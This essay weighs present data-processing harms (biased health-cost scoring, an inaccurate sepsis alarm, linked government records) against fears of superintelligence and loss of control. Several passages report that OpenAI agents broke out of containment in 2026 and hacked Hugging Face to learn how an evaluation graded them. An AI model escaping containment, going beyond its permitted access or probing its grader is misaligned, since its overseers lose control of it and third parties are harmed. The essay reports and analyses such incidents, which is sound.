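# Should Worry About AI Focus on Data-Processing Harms or on Robots and Superintelligence?

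## The two worries and the systems they concern

People who worry about artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about what the danger is. Some worry about software that hospitals, police forces, courts and welfare offices already use to score, identify and sort people. Others worry about machines so capable that their makers could no longer correct or stop them. Many people hold both worries, and some of them think the two have the same causes. The disagreement matters in practice because legislators and researchers have limited time, and a law that suits one danger may do nothing about the other.

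In September 2026 the dispute reached a much larger public. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from the AI company Anthropic and, in a series of posts, accused it and its rival OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. The posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). The headline of Jacobin's *AI Destruction Isn't Hypothetical. It's Already Here* (2026) sums up the reply, which came within weeks. Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who studies bias in AI, argued similarly in an interview with Goodman, *The Real Existential Risk Is AI Company CEOs* (2026), that company leaders advertise superintelligence when they ought to be discussing "faulty, unreliable systems".

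The question is difficult partly because "AI" refers to several quite different kinds of software, and the two camps tend to picture different ones.

### How a prediction system works

Most of the harms that critics such as Gebru point to involve prediction systems, software that learns patterns from past records and gives a new case a score or a label. Suppose a tax office wants to know which returns hide income. It starts with returns from earlier years, each showing the declared income, trade, deductions and address, and whether an auditor found anything wrong. Someone then has to choose the target, the column that the software will learn to predict. The office would like to predict cheating, but it only has a record of what auditors found. That record is a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the one that matters, and the two can differ widely. A cheat whom nobody audited looks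 honest in the records, and if auditors spent ten years visiting mainly restaurants, restaurants will look like the place where people cheat.

The software adjusts the weight it gives to each item in the old returns until its output fits the known results as closely as possible. It can then give a new return, whose result nobody knows, a score such as 0.83 on a scale from 0 to 1. A manager sets a threshold, perhaps 0.8, and every return that scores above it goes on a list. Then an auditor opens the file, or a clerk freezes the refund. Data-processing harm arises when a system collects, links or scores records about people and someone acts on the result. The harm can begin at any of these steps, including the ones that don't involve a computer.

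The number of innocent people on the list depends largely on the base rate and the false positive rate. The base rate is the share of a group that has the condition or outcome in question. The false positive rate is the share of people *without* it whom the system flags. Suppose that 10,000 people file tax returns and 2 percent of them, 200 people, hide income. The system catches 180 of the 200. With a false positive rate of 5 percent, it also flags 490 of the 9,800 honest filers. The list then has 670 names on it, and 73 percent of them belong to honest filers.

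If 20 percent of filers cheated instead, the same software, with the same error rates, would flag 1,800 cheats and 400 honest people, so only 18 percent of the list would be innocent. An outsider can learn little from accuracy figures without knowing the base rate. The manager could raise the threshold to spare some honest filers, but more cheats would get through. No threshold eliminates both errors unless the scores separate the two groups perfectly. How much a false flag hurts depends on what the office does next. A second look at the file does the filer no harm, but a frozen refund may mean a missed rent payment.

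### General-purpose models, agents and superintelligence

The models behind chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude also start from prediction. They learn from enormous amounts of text to predict the next word, or more exactly the next fragment of a word. A model that does this well enough can continue a question with an answer, or a description of a program with the program. Developers then train it further, rewarding output that people prefer or that solves a set problem. The result is a general-purpose model, which people can use for many tasks that nobody built it specifically to do.

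An AI agent is a general-purpose model set up to pursue a task over many steps by using tools, accounts or other software. The model receives a goal and a description of its tools, which might include a web browser and an email account. It writes a command, ordinary software carries the command out, and the result goes back to the model as text. The model then writes the next command, and this can go on for hours. Business Today's *Could AI really kill us all?* points out that agents are attractive because nobody has to supervise each step, and that for the same reason their mistakes can pile up before anyone intervenes.

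Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. It goes further than "artificial general intelligence", which usually means AI able to match people at most tasks, and which Ghaffary describes as poorly defined in *Silicon Valley voices growing concern over existential risks of AI*. The word can also confuse newspaper readers because President Donald Trump's administration now uses "Super Intelligence" for AI of every kind. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* makes clear that Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, meant the narrower sense when he wrote in November 2026 that superintelligence "is arriving".

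The fear about such systems is loss of control, in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system that acts against their interests. Extinction risk is the chance that AI leads to the death of all humans. Existential risk also includes permanent collapse or subjugation.

Neither worry requires a robot. Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* traces the popular image to Karel Čapek's 1920 play *R.U.R.*, in which artificial workers called robots, from the Czech word for indentured labour, rise up and wipe out humanity. The tax office's system is a file on a server, and a clerk freezes the refund. Ghaffary recounts how OpenAI's agents broke out of their containment in 2026 and into another organisation's website, an incident that involved only software. Superintelligence is defined by intellectual ability, and a system with that ability and a bank account could presumably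 pay people to do physical work. Bodies do add ways to cause damage, most obviously in the case of armed drones. But the fact that robots still fall over is not a good reason to dismiss the fear of losing control of AI.

### Two arguments from 1965

Both worries are older than the systems that now provoke them. The statistician I. J. Good (1966) defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, in all intellectual activities. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still, and Good concluded that this "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. He added that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

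This argument is weak where it assumes that a machine that can improve its own design once will find each further improvement as easy. Good offered no measurements on this point because in 1965 there was nothing to measure. The abstract of *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* opens with the claim that human survival depends on building the machine early, so the paper was not a call to stop. Good also thought it more likely than not that someone would build it within the twentieth century, a forecast that a later essay, *Technological Singularity*, repeats. The date was wrong, but the worry still centres on his condition that the machine be docile.

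In April of the same year a committee of economists made a far more mundane proposal, a national data center that would preserve federal data and supply scholars with aggregate results. According to *Statistical Dèjá Vu*, a history by a Census Bureau historian (Kraus, 2013), the committee had found 20 federal agencies holding more than 600 major data sets on about 100 million punchcards and 30,000 computer tapes. Researchers could not obtain most of the data or even learn what existed. In December Edgar Dunn, a consultant to the government's Bureau of the Budget, endorsed the plan but argued that storage was secondary to the ability to associate one set of records with another, which the government lacked.

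A statistician would have seen that as an obvious improvement, but to Congress it looked like a dossier on every citizen. Time reported that Cornelius Gallagher, who chaired the House subcommittee on invasion of privacy, and some others saw the center as a "computerized fact vampire". When he opened the House hearings in July 1966, Gallagher complained that the computer "neither forgives nor forgets" (quoted from the record in Holt's *60 Years Ago, Congress Warned Us About the Surveillance State. What Happened?*). The planners replied, fairly, that they wanted statistics and had no interest in individuals, though Kraus thinks they explained this badly. But their critics had noticed a real risk, because software that can join a person's tax and hospital records for research can join them for any other purpose.

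Paul Baran, an engineer whose work helped to shape the internet, added at the hearings that separate computer systems would threaten privacy just as much as one large data center if somebody connected them. Gallagher later warned that welfare departments, credit bureaus, hospitals and police forces were building their own small data centers, and that these "can be linked". On that view, refusing to build the large center would do very little to protect privacy.

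Congress still refused. The House committee asked the government to stop work until it could guarantee privacy protections, and by 1970 the plan had been abandoned. In 1973 an advisory committee to the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare published *Records, Computers, and the Rights of Citizens*, which treated the people in the files as "data subjects" entitled to some control over how others use their information. The committee recommended a federal "Code of Fair Information Practice" with rules on openness and on passing data to third parties. The government did not adopt the code at the time, but the code influenced the Privacy Act of 1974.

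Holt regards the outcome as a hollow victory. Drawing on the historian Margaret O'Mara, she argues that the reformers won a right to know what federal databases contained but left open whether anyone should have gathered the information. She adds that they hardly touched private companies, which later became the main keepers of Americans' personal data. It is hard to prove that a different law in 1974 would have prevented this. But the episode does show that the fear of linked records had a detailed political history, including hearings and a statute, decades before anyone used the words "artificial intelligence" to describe it.

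### How statistical prediction took the name "artificial intelligence"

The term "artificial intelligence" comes from a 1955 grant application by John McCarthy and three colleagues for a summer workshop at Dartmouth College. The workshop was based on the conjecture that people could describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. *Artificial Intelligence* (Dick, 2019) traces what became of that project. The dominant approach after the workshop treated the mind as a processor of symbols under formal rules, and researchers tried to find the rules behind chess, mathematics or medical diagnosis. A rival school, which also took human thinking as its model, interviewed experts and tried to write down what they knew.

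Researchers in machine learning, the family of methods behind prediction systems, gave up that aim and instead seek accurate predictions by whatever means work. Artificial neural networks, which date from the 1940s and 1950s, began as imitations of brain cells. They remained in use after this change, but by Dick's account they had lost nearly all connection with real brains by the 1960s. Many researchers in the field would not have described their work as artificial intelligence in the old sense, but companies and institutions gave it that name, and the name stuck.

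Speech recognition shows how the change happened. In the 1970s, a group at IBM stopped trying to encode the rules of language and instead calculated which sequence of words was most likely, based on a large stock of examples. The examples came from an antitrust case that began in 1969, during which IBM had paid a warehouse of keypunch operators to type up more than 100,000 pages of testimony, about 100 million words. Xiaochang Li, who interviewed the researchers, describes this work in Issues in Science and Technology's *History Can Help Us Chart AI’s Future* and argues that the method's faults are inherent in its design. A system that predicts the output of a process without any account of how the process works is easy to mislead, and more data will not necessarily fix this.

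Dick argues that such systems can predict *that* something is the case without explaining *why*, which limits how far anyone can hold them, or the people who use them, to account. Someone whose refund has been frozen, for example, would object to not being told why.

Her essay also observed that the most powerful systems of 2019 showed a rather limited range of intelligent behaviour, which is no longer true. General-purpose models still learn by predicting, but their output is no longer just a score for one kind of case. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the hardest problems in mathematics, found by working with Claude. According to Common Dreams, which described the proof as unverified when it reported the exchange, Wang's warning was an implicit reaction to that announcement. Li's description of language models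 as gauging only how likely a string of text is fits the first stage of their training, but it has failed as a guide to what they can do. The explanation is still missing, however, and its absence now troubles engineers who want to know what an agent will do next as well as citizens who want to know why an office turned them down.

### The dispute since 2014

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher, published *Superintelligence* in 2014 and brought Good's old argument to a wide readership. The best-known retort came in April 2015, when Pedro Domingos, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Washington, told the campus newspaper that the problem with computers was that "they're too stupid and they've already taken over the world". *Pedro Domingos and Dan Weld on the future of Artificial Intelligence*, UW CSE's summary of the newspaper article, pairs the remark with an acknowledgement that machines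 with broad intelligence, though a long way off, would need safeguards, but people often repeat the line as if it settled the matter. Domingos was describing the computers of 2015. "Too stupid" has become less accurate since then, and the claim that computers have already taken over looks, if anything, stronger.

In 2016 the mathematician Cathy O'Neil published *Weapons of Math Destruction*, which brought the case against scoring systems to general readers, much as Bostrom had brought them the worry about superintelligence. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, released a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The statement's signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, who had just left Google to speak more freely about AI's dangers, and the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic. Critics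 now had to respond to a warning from the industry itself, and many trusted it less for that reason.

Ghaffary reports that by late July 2026 more than 1,000 employees of the major AI companies had signed a petition calling for a way to slow AI development. Coxon resigned on 8 September. On 29 September the heads of several of the companies signed voluntary safety standards at the White House, with President Trump beside them. Two days later Gebru told Goodman that what was really happening was "regulatory capture", in which an industry gets to write its own rules.

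## The case for putting data-processing harms first

Gebru's complaint about regulatory capture is part of a broader view that lawmakers and journalists should deal first with the harm AI systems do now. She is probably its best-known advocate. Ethan Zuckerman, who hosts a podcast for the Initiative for Digital Public Infrastructure, credits her and Joy Buolamwini, another computer scientist, with helping to document racial bias in face recognition in their paper "Gender Shades". Gebru left Google in 2020 after a dispute over a research paper and later founded the Distributed AI Research Institute, where Alex Hanna is director of research. She also wrote "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a critique of large language models, with Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, and others.

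Meredith Whittaker, the president of the messaging service Signal, and AlgorithmWatch, a European research and advocacy group, reach similar conclusions. The members of this camp differ most over how capable AI may become.

### Harms that people can investigate

Data-processing harms have already happened, so people can investigate how they came about. In Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, Bender and Hanna list wrongful arrests, defamation, deepfake pornography, discrimination in housing, criminal justice and health care, and wage theft through management software. In most of these cases, someone can document the harm with a record such as a court file or a payslip.

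Gebru described one such case to The Markup. A Palestinian man posted "good morning" on Facebook, the site's software translated it as "attack them", and police arrested him. A worse program might have produced a garbled phrase that made the reader suspicious, but this translation was fluent and gave no hint of the error. An investigator can trace the steps from the post to the arrest and see where someone should have intervened, most obviously by asking an Arabic speaker.

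"Gender Shades" made another kind of failure measurable. A face-analysis product can have a low overall error rate but a high one for darker-skinned women, so Buolamwini and Gebru tested products on each group separately. Their method needs no theory of intelligence, and a company can repeat the test after changing its software.

Bender and Hanna don't estimate the size of the harms they list, and they call discrimination "routine" without saying how often it happens. Their list also goes well beyond data-processing harm to include the contractors who label disturbing material so that chatbots won't reproduce it, and employees whom companies lay off and then rehire at lower pay to correct the software's output. Thomas Dekeyser, who wrote a history of resistance to machines, mentioned data centers in NPR's *Could AI kill us all?* (2026) because some of their neighbours face higher bills or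 lose access to clean water. These complaints are reasonable, but a rule about water use wouldn't help a man whom police arrested over a translation. The argument is strongest when it concerns a particular system, such as one that a hospital, police force, court or welfare office uses to make decisions about people.

If people can document a harm, they can tell whether a remedy has helped, which is a good reason to start work on it. But being able to document a harm doesn't make it larger than one that has yet to occur.

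### Whose danger counts

Belshaw's *Meredith Whittaker on AI doomerism* quotes an interview in which Whittaker names low-wage workers, Black people, women, disabled people and people in countries close to climate catastrophe as those whom AI systems already harm or put at risk. She argues that if society waits for a threat that also includes "the most privileged person in the entire world", this implies that threats to everyone else don't matter until they reach that person.

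In an interview with Duran (2026), *The real danger of AI (w/ Timnit Gebru)*, Gebru says that in 2015 she asked Elon Musk, the head of SpaceX, why he worried about AI as an existential risk when there was climate change. Musk answered that climate change would not kill every human, but that AI could. By that standard, a disaster that killed hundreds of millions of people, most of them poor, would matter less than one that might kill everybody. Gebru thinks billionaires fear the end of the world because their privilege protects them from everything else.

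Her explanation may fit some billionaires, but it does not account for the AI company employees who signed the petition for a slowdown. Extinction would also kill the poor. Whittaker's version is stronger because Whittaker makes no claim about anyone's psychology. She objects to waiting, and that objection has real force against a government that postpones rules on welfare software until it has dealt with superintelligence, but much less against somebody who wants to act on both now.

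### Who answers for the machine

Gebru told Goodman that the companies lobby for "self-policing and self-regulation" so that nobody can hold them liable under existing laws. Laws against discrimination, defamation and the underpayment of wages apply to an employer or a landlord whether a person or a program made the decision. A court can hear such a case without settling what intelligence is, and the defendant is an identifiable person or company.

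AlgorithmWatch takes this approach. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Müller and Spielkamp describe the group's methods for assessing a system's effects on fundamental rights. These methods are meant to compare risks systematically while making clear what such comparisons leave out. The group's researchers also studied safeguards meant to stop language models from spreading election misinformation. They found that the safeguards failed to recognise and protect regional candidates in Germany and Switzerland, a problem a developer could act on.

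Existing law is less help to people who never learn that a system scored them. A rental applicant ranked last by a landlord's software will usually hear only that the flat has gone. To make a case, even an applicant who suspects the software was at fault would need its records and probably the other applicants' results, which the landlord may not have and the vendor may refuse to release. So the claim that present law is enough seems too optimistic, though much of this law does exist and enforcing it doesn't depend on any forecast about AI.

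Supporters of this view also argue that the way people talk about AI obscures who is responsible for it. *The Other AIs*, published in The Contrarian, calls superintelligence "the ultimate accountability sink", using the writer Dan Davies's term for an arrangement that lets people pass blame along until nobody holds it. The article argues that public discussion of what a machine might decide to do draws attention away from what its makers are choosing to do. Dekeyser made the same point to NPR about "rogue" agents, arguing that the company itself produced the conditions in which an agent goes rogue.

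Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, report that in summer 2026 hundreds of OpenAI's agents broke out and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find out how an evaluation graded them. A journalist could write that the agents escaped, or that OpenAI ran a test it failed to contain. Both descriptions are accurate, but only the second makes clear that OpenAI owes Hugging Face an explanation.

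This is a sound objection to the way people talk about such incidents, but it doesn't show that the incidents are unimportant, because a company can be fully responsible for a system and still be unable to stop it. Liability determines who pays afterwards. It may also make companies more careful beforehand, but only about damage that they could conceivably pay for and that leaves the courts able to function.

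Müller and Spielkamp go further and accuse many AI leaders of technological determinism, the belief that technology advances along a fixed path whatever people choose. Once officials accept that superintelligence is coming, they ask how to make it safe instead of whether anyone should build it, or under what constraints. In a CNN interview reported in Fakti's *AI Should Not Be Reduced to a National Security Issue*, Gebru similarly objects that treating AI purely as a national security issue can remove decisions about it from public debate. "Don't forget that we all have the ability to act", she said.

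The charge of determinism fits some company heads. Müller and Spielkamp quote Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, saying that the company was confident it knew how to build artificial general intelligence. But the charge doesn't fit the employees who petitioned for a way to slow development, since there would be no point in trying to slow something they thought was inevitable. Like Gebru, those employees believe people can still choose.

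### Doubts about superintelligence itself

Some members of this camp think that superintelligence is a fantasy. Gebru told Duran that she keeps having to tell reporters that "magical machine gods don't exist". When they ask how she knows, she replies that she is not the person they should be asking, presumably because she thinks the burden of proof lies with those who predict such machines. Bender and Hanna argued in Scientific American that language models produce fluent text without any understanding of it, "let alone the ability to reason", and compared them to enormous Magic 8 Balls, toys that give random answers to questions. Their podcast episode *Bernie Goes Down the X-Risk Rabbithole (with Dr. Nathalie Maréchal)* (2026) criticizes a panel about AI's existential threat that Senator Bernie Sanders hosted.

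In their article, Bender and Hanna objected that nobody could test OpenAI's claim that GPT-4 could solve new problems that were not in its training data, because OpenAI would not release or even describe the data. That was a fair criticism at the time. But open problems in mathematics allow such a test without access to the data, because a model can't copy a solution that nobody has found. In October 2026, OpenAI released solutions to 90 of the top 500 open problems, as the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *AI #189*.

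Even if the model doesn't understand its proofs, that tells us little about what such a system can do, and the fear of losing control depends on what it can do. Like Li's description of language models, the claim that they cannot reason has not held up. But the arguments about arrests, wages and liability don't depend on that claim. A translation program that gets a man arrested does the same harm whether or not a related program can prove theorems.

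AlgorithmWatch never relied on that claim. Müller and Spielkamp call superintelligence hypothetical but say they take long-term risks seriously, including those from increasingly powerful models. They object to longtermism, which they define as the idea that the far-future effects of our actions should dominate decisions made today. They accept that work on present accountability and work on long-term safety could inform each other, but not when one side treats extinction as so important that no present harm, including a violation of human rights, could outweigh it.

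Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of AI companies, takes a middle position in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026). He dismisses the idea that AI will wipe out humanity by 2030 and thinks the constant attention to it has made things worse, but he also writes that there are many real risks.

### "Normal technology"

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists, are often mistakenly grouped with the sceptics. Their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), compares AI to electricity and the internet, both of which changed society enormously. They reject treating AI as something like a separate species, highly autonomous and potentially superintelligent. "We're not AI skeptics", Narayanan told a conference of machine-learning researchers in July, adding that the essay compares AI's importance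 to that of the industrial revolution (*What will be left for us to work on?*, 2026).

Narayanan and Kapoor expect society to change only as fast as people and organisations adapt, even while the technology improves quickly. Suppose AI finds promising new drugs ten times faster than chemists do. Patients still can't take them until doctors have run clinical trials, which last for years because regulators want to know whether the drugs are safe. Better software does not shorten the trials by itself. Similarly, people in law firms and schools have to change how they work before a new capability makes much difference.

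Narayanan said that the framework holds "unless and until there is some future discontinuity", and gave the example of recursive self-improvement, a newer name for Good's intelligence explosion. The two sides therefore disagree more about how likely such a discontinuity is, and how much it could change outside the laboratory, than about whether it would matter.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan announced STABL, a research organisation that will try to measure progress towards it. They say AI has advanced rapidly on tasks whose results are easy to check, but they see a growing gap between its performance on these tasks and on open-ended work. In their first trial, expert reviewers firmly rejected the research papers that leading AI agents produced. They plan to repeat the trial as models improve, so their position, unlike Gebru's,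 comes with a test that could prove it wrong.

They also want what they call a broad portfolio of defenses. Alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what people intend, is only one part of it. They consider resilience, society's ability to withstand and recover from damage, the most neglected part. This position does not put present harms first. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor explained that they were moving away from writing about AI's present and near-term effects, the subject of their earlier book *AI Snake Oil*. Kapoor and colleagues now also criticise people who treat existing institutions as fixed and resist AI to protect them, for example by opposing self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers.

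Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who wrote *AI as Normal Technology*, have critics on both sides. The education writer Audrey Watters titled a November talk *Refusing "Normal Technology"* (2026), and pointed out how different the new label is, at least as rhetoric. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, written by forecasters who expect AI to transform the world quickly, attributes to Narayanan and Kapoor the thesis that superintelligence is "somewhere between meaningless and impossible". Whatever their original essay implied, that summary is hard to reconcile with their research programme, in which they take recursive self-improvement seriously enough to look for early signs of it.

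### The argument from motive

Many people who want to put present harms first also argue that companies talk about extinction because it pays. Bender summarized this argument in a 2023 post, quoted in The Nation's *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*: if AI could take over the world, "it must be something amazing". Cal Newport, a computer scientist at Georgetown University, calls the practice "doom trolling". Richard Seymour argues in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) that insiders who warn of extinction are in effect claiming that their work is supremely important and needs unprecedented investment.

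Gebru thinks the warnings carry a coded message that AI will bring utopia if "the good guys" control it and an apocalypse if anyone else does. She told Duran that OpenAI and Anthropic had been stepping up this rhetoric with share sales approaching and defence contracts in prospect. Müller and Spielkamp add that superintelligence is a convenient worry for a company, because profits are safe if it stays under control and will no longer matter if it doesn't. A rule against discriminatory software, by contrast, would cost companies money this year.

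Natasha Lennard published *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* (Lennard, 2026) in mid-September 2026, just after Altman, Musk and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had all called for slower development. She found the timing of their calls suspicious because opposition to data centers and to AI in classrooms was growing across party lines. Whatever the three men believe, she argued, talk of existential risk is a "highly convenient" way to avoid addressing known harms.

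The resignations are the most obvious problem for the argument. The Nation remarks that nobody has explained how Coxon's attack on Anthropic could be marketing for the company. "This is not a marketing stunt", Coxon wrote in posts quoted by The Washington Times (2026), adding that many executives and senior researchers sound calmer in the press than in private. He later pledged to donate his equity, according to Mowshowitz's *AI #195*. Ghaffary reports that several other safety staff had resigned from major AI companies in the preceding months.

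Whistleblowers can also gain from speaking out. The newsletter Big Technology mentions podcast appearances, book deals and jobs at lobby groups, though it adds that these don't invalidate the warnings. The critics would do better to concede that the staff are sincere. The Contrarian accepts that the industry has many true believers, and argues that their view became standard there partly because it was useful. A company that needs enormous investment may well promote people who think its product will decide the fate of humanity, without any of them having to lie. But this weakens the original accusation considerably, because sincere warnings aren't a sales pitch in any ordinary sense.

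Big Technology thinks the warnings hurt sales, because they encourage politicians to call for hearings and pauses just when companies need rapid growth to justify their valuations. It says that if the warnings are marketing, they are "a massive failure". Lennard herself noted that AI stocks had fallen during the latest round of warnings. The Nation cites a Pew poll in which the share of American adults who were more concerned than excited about AI rose from 37 percent in 2021 to 52 percent in 2026.

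None of this is conclusive. Stocks fall for many reasons, the Pew question covers every kind of concern, and Big Technology was making a forecast. *AI #195* records that Anthropic went ahead with its share sale in November, so the warnings evidently did not prevent it. The Nation judges that years of such talk don't seem to have hurt the companies with investors, but that it isn't clear the talk has helped either.

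Another problem with Gebru's explanation is that it accounts equally well for a share sale and for its cancellation, so neither is evidence for it. On 5 November she said both that the companies had been amplifying the rhetoric with share sales coming up and that they were now using it as an excuse not to sell shares.

### Who writes the rules

There is better evidence for part of the claim that companies use fear to shape regulation. They certainly try to shape it. Mowshowitz, who takes the risk of extinction very seriously, reported in *AI #191* that Anthropic had been offering Congress a draft bill similar to the FRONTIER Act but weaker. The Nation notes that most of the measures Amodei proposed in September were voluntary. These facts closely fit Gebru's complaint about self-regulation.

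Fear does not appear to be the usual method, however. Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) found 249 instances in 100 news articles of large AI companies and governments bending regulation to the companies' interests. The most common justifications were that regulation stifles innovation, that it is red tape, and that the national interest is at stake. Industries that want fewer rules often make these arguments, and a company can make them without mentioning extinction. The count may miss quieter lobbying that reporters did not cover. Still, the findings support the charge of regulatory capture but give little support to the idea that extinction talk is the main tool.

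People with very different aims also make the accusation. In a PBS discussion carried by TPT, the reporter Amrith Ramkumar said that David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises President Trump on AI, accuses companies such as Anthropic of regulatory capture when they make gloomy claims. Venture capitalists have interests in AI policy too, so if having an interest were enough to refute a claim, Sacks's accusation would fail along with Anthropic's warnings.

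A speaker's motive matters when listeners have only the speaker's word to go on, though a claim that serves the speaker's interests can still be true. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10 percent. Big Technology calls such figures guesswork, and it is reasonable to give them less weight when they come from people whose employer benefits from seeming powerful.

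The Hugging Face attack is different because the case for taking it seriously rests on a record of what the software did, not on anyone's opinion. The Nation describes a 91-page report by independent researchers invited by OpenAI to investigate, and says that the agents left tens of thousands of messages detailing what they had done. Outside investigators also brought many of the other incidents to light. When asked to debunk one account of the attack, Gebru did not adequately address the record. She answered that she had not spent decades in research to explain that the Cookie Monster isn't real.

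Bender's criticism of the news coverage is more persuasive. Prospect reports her complaint about "how expertise is being constructed". In her view, the coverage treats industry insiders as authorities whether they promise paradise or disaster, and ignores their critics or confines them to a "sceptics box". People who train models know a great deal about them, but may know little about courts, labour markets or how a government would respond to an emergency. Marcus applies this distinction to Coxon, who had spent about three years at the two companies and could testify to what people there were thinking, but also spoke about matters outside his expertise.

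The practical demand behind the argument from motive is that AI companies should not write the rules that bind them. That demand can be justified even if the companies' warnings are true. Amodei wrote in September that a swarm of agents might be capable of taking over the entire internet within a year. If he is right, Congress has even more reason to get its draft bills from someone other than Anthropic.

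## Prediction in medicine

Medicine offers some of the clearest evidence about prediction systems because hospitals keep detailed records of what happens to their patients. Doctors can also run trials that compare patients treated with the software's help to patients given ordinary care. This comparison matters because ordinary care has faults too.

### Cost in place of illness

Many American health systems run "high-risk care management" programmes, which give people with complicated illnesses extra help such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. Because the places are expensive, health systems use commercial software to choose who gets them. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), published in Science by Ziad Obermeyer and three colleagues, examined one widely used product. The team had the software's input data and the target it had learned to predict, as well as its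 output, which is usually all that outsiders can see.

The sample consisted of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white primary care patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The software used a year of each patient's insurance claims data (age, sex, diagnoses, medicines and costs, but not race) to predict the cost of their care the following year. The hospital used this prediction as a risk score. It automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile for the programme and asked doctors to consider anyone above the 55th.

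Obermeyer and colleagues report that, among patients with scores at the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8. A count of recorded conditions is itself a proxy, and it could miss illness in people who seldom see a doctor. But laboratory results and blood pressure readings also showed more severe diabetes, hypertension and anaemia among Black patients at a given score.

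The explanation is that the software predicted spending. Among people with the same number of chronic illnesses, Black patients' care cost $1,801 less per year on average than white patients'. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons, including the difficulty of getting to a clinic or away from a job, distrust of doctors, and the way doctors treat Black patients. The software predicted spending about equally well for both groups. At the median score, care went on to cost $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for white patients, so anyone who checked only those predictions would have judged the software fair.

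Suppose two patients both have diabetes, high blood pressure and failing kidneys, and are equally ill. The first lives near a hospital, sees specialists regularly and has bills of $10,000 a year. The second works shifts a long bus ride away, skips appointments and has bills of $7,000. The software predicts both figures to the dollar, and the programme enrols everyone with a predicted cost above $8,000, so only the first patient gets a nurse. More data would not help the second patient, because the prediction is already perfect. Removing race from the data would not help either, because the patients' bills would still differ. The hospital could lower the threshold to $6,500, but it would then also admit healthier people who spend that much. If the software predicted the number of active illnesses instead, the two patients would get the same score.

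Obermeyer's team tested such a change by training new models on the same hospital's data, each with a different target. Among the 3 percent of patients whom each model scored highest, the share who were Black was 14.1 percent when the target was total cost and 26.7 percent when it was active chronic conditions. The group chosen by the chronic-conditions model accounted for less of the hospital's spending, 12.1 percent against 16.5 percent, which would matter to a manager trying mainly to save money. The larger rise that people often quote, from 17.7 to 46.5 percent, comes from a simulation in which the team swapped healthier white patients for sicker Black ones until those at the margin were equally ill.

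The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found the same bias. It and the researchers then tried a target that combined health with cost, which cut the excess illness among Black patients at a given score by 84 percent. People who study advanced AI worry about a similar gap between a measurable target and the real aim, but in this case developers could narrow it by changing the variable the algorithm predicted.

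Doctors had the final say on many enrolments, but they corrected little of the bias. Of the patients who entered the programme, 19.2 percent were Black. Random selection among people with similar scores would have given 18.3 percent, and choosing the sickest among them would have given 26.9 percent. The study did not follow what happened to patients who went without the extra help, so it did not measure the harm, which depends on how much good the programme does.

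### The sepsis alarm

Sepsis is a dangerous reaction to infection that can shut down organs, and early treatment saves lives. Epic Systems, which makes the record-keeping software in many American hospitals, released a model in 2018 that scores each patient's risk every 15 minutes. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested it on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, 2,552 of which involved sepsis.

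The Michigan team's main measure was the area under the curve, which is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random guessing would give 0.5 and a perfect model 1. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, but the team found 0.63. According to the study's abstract, at the threshold the team examined, the model flagged 6,971 patients, 18 percent of the total, but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 sepsis cases. It caught the other 843, so about 12 percent of the flagged patients had sepsis. Doctors had already treated many of these 843 promptly. Only 183 of them had not received timely antibiotics, about one for every 38 patients flagged.

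This was another problem with the target. Karandeep Singh, who led the work, explained in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic had defined sepsis by billing codes and dated its onset from the moment a clinician intervened. The model had therefore learned to predict when doctors would recognise sepsis, although an alarm is meant to help with the cases they miss. Singh did not accuse Epic of calculation errors; the two sides had defined sepsis differently.

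The university had already paused the alerts in April 2020, weeks after the hospital's first Covid patient arrived, when nurses complained of too many alarms, according to *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*. In 2022, Epic released a second version of the model, which hospitals train on their own records using a clinical definition of sepsis instead of billing codes.

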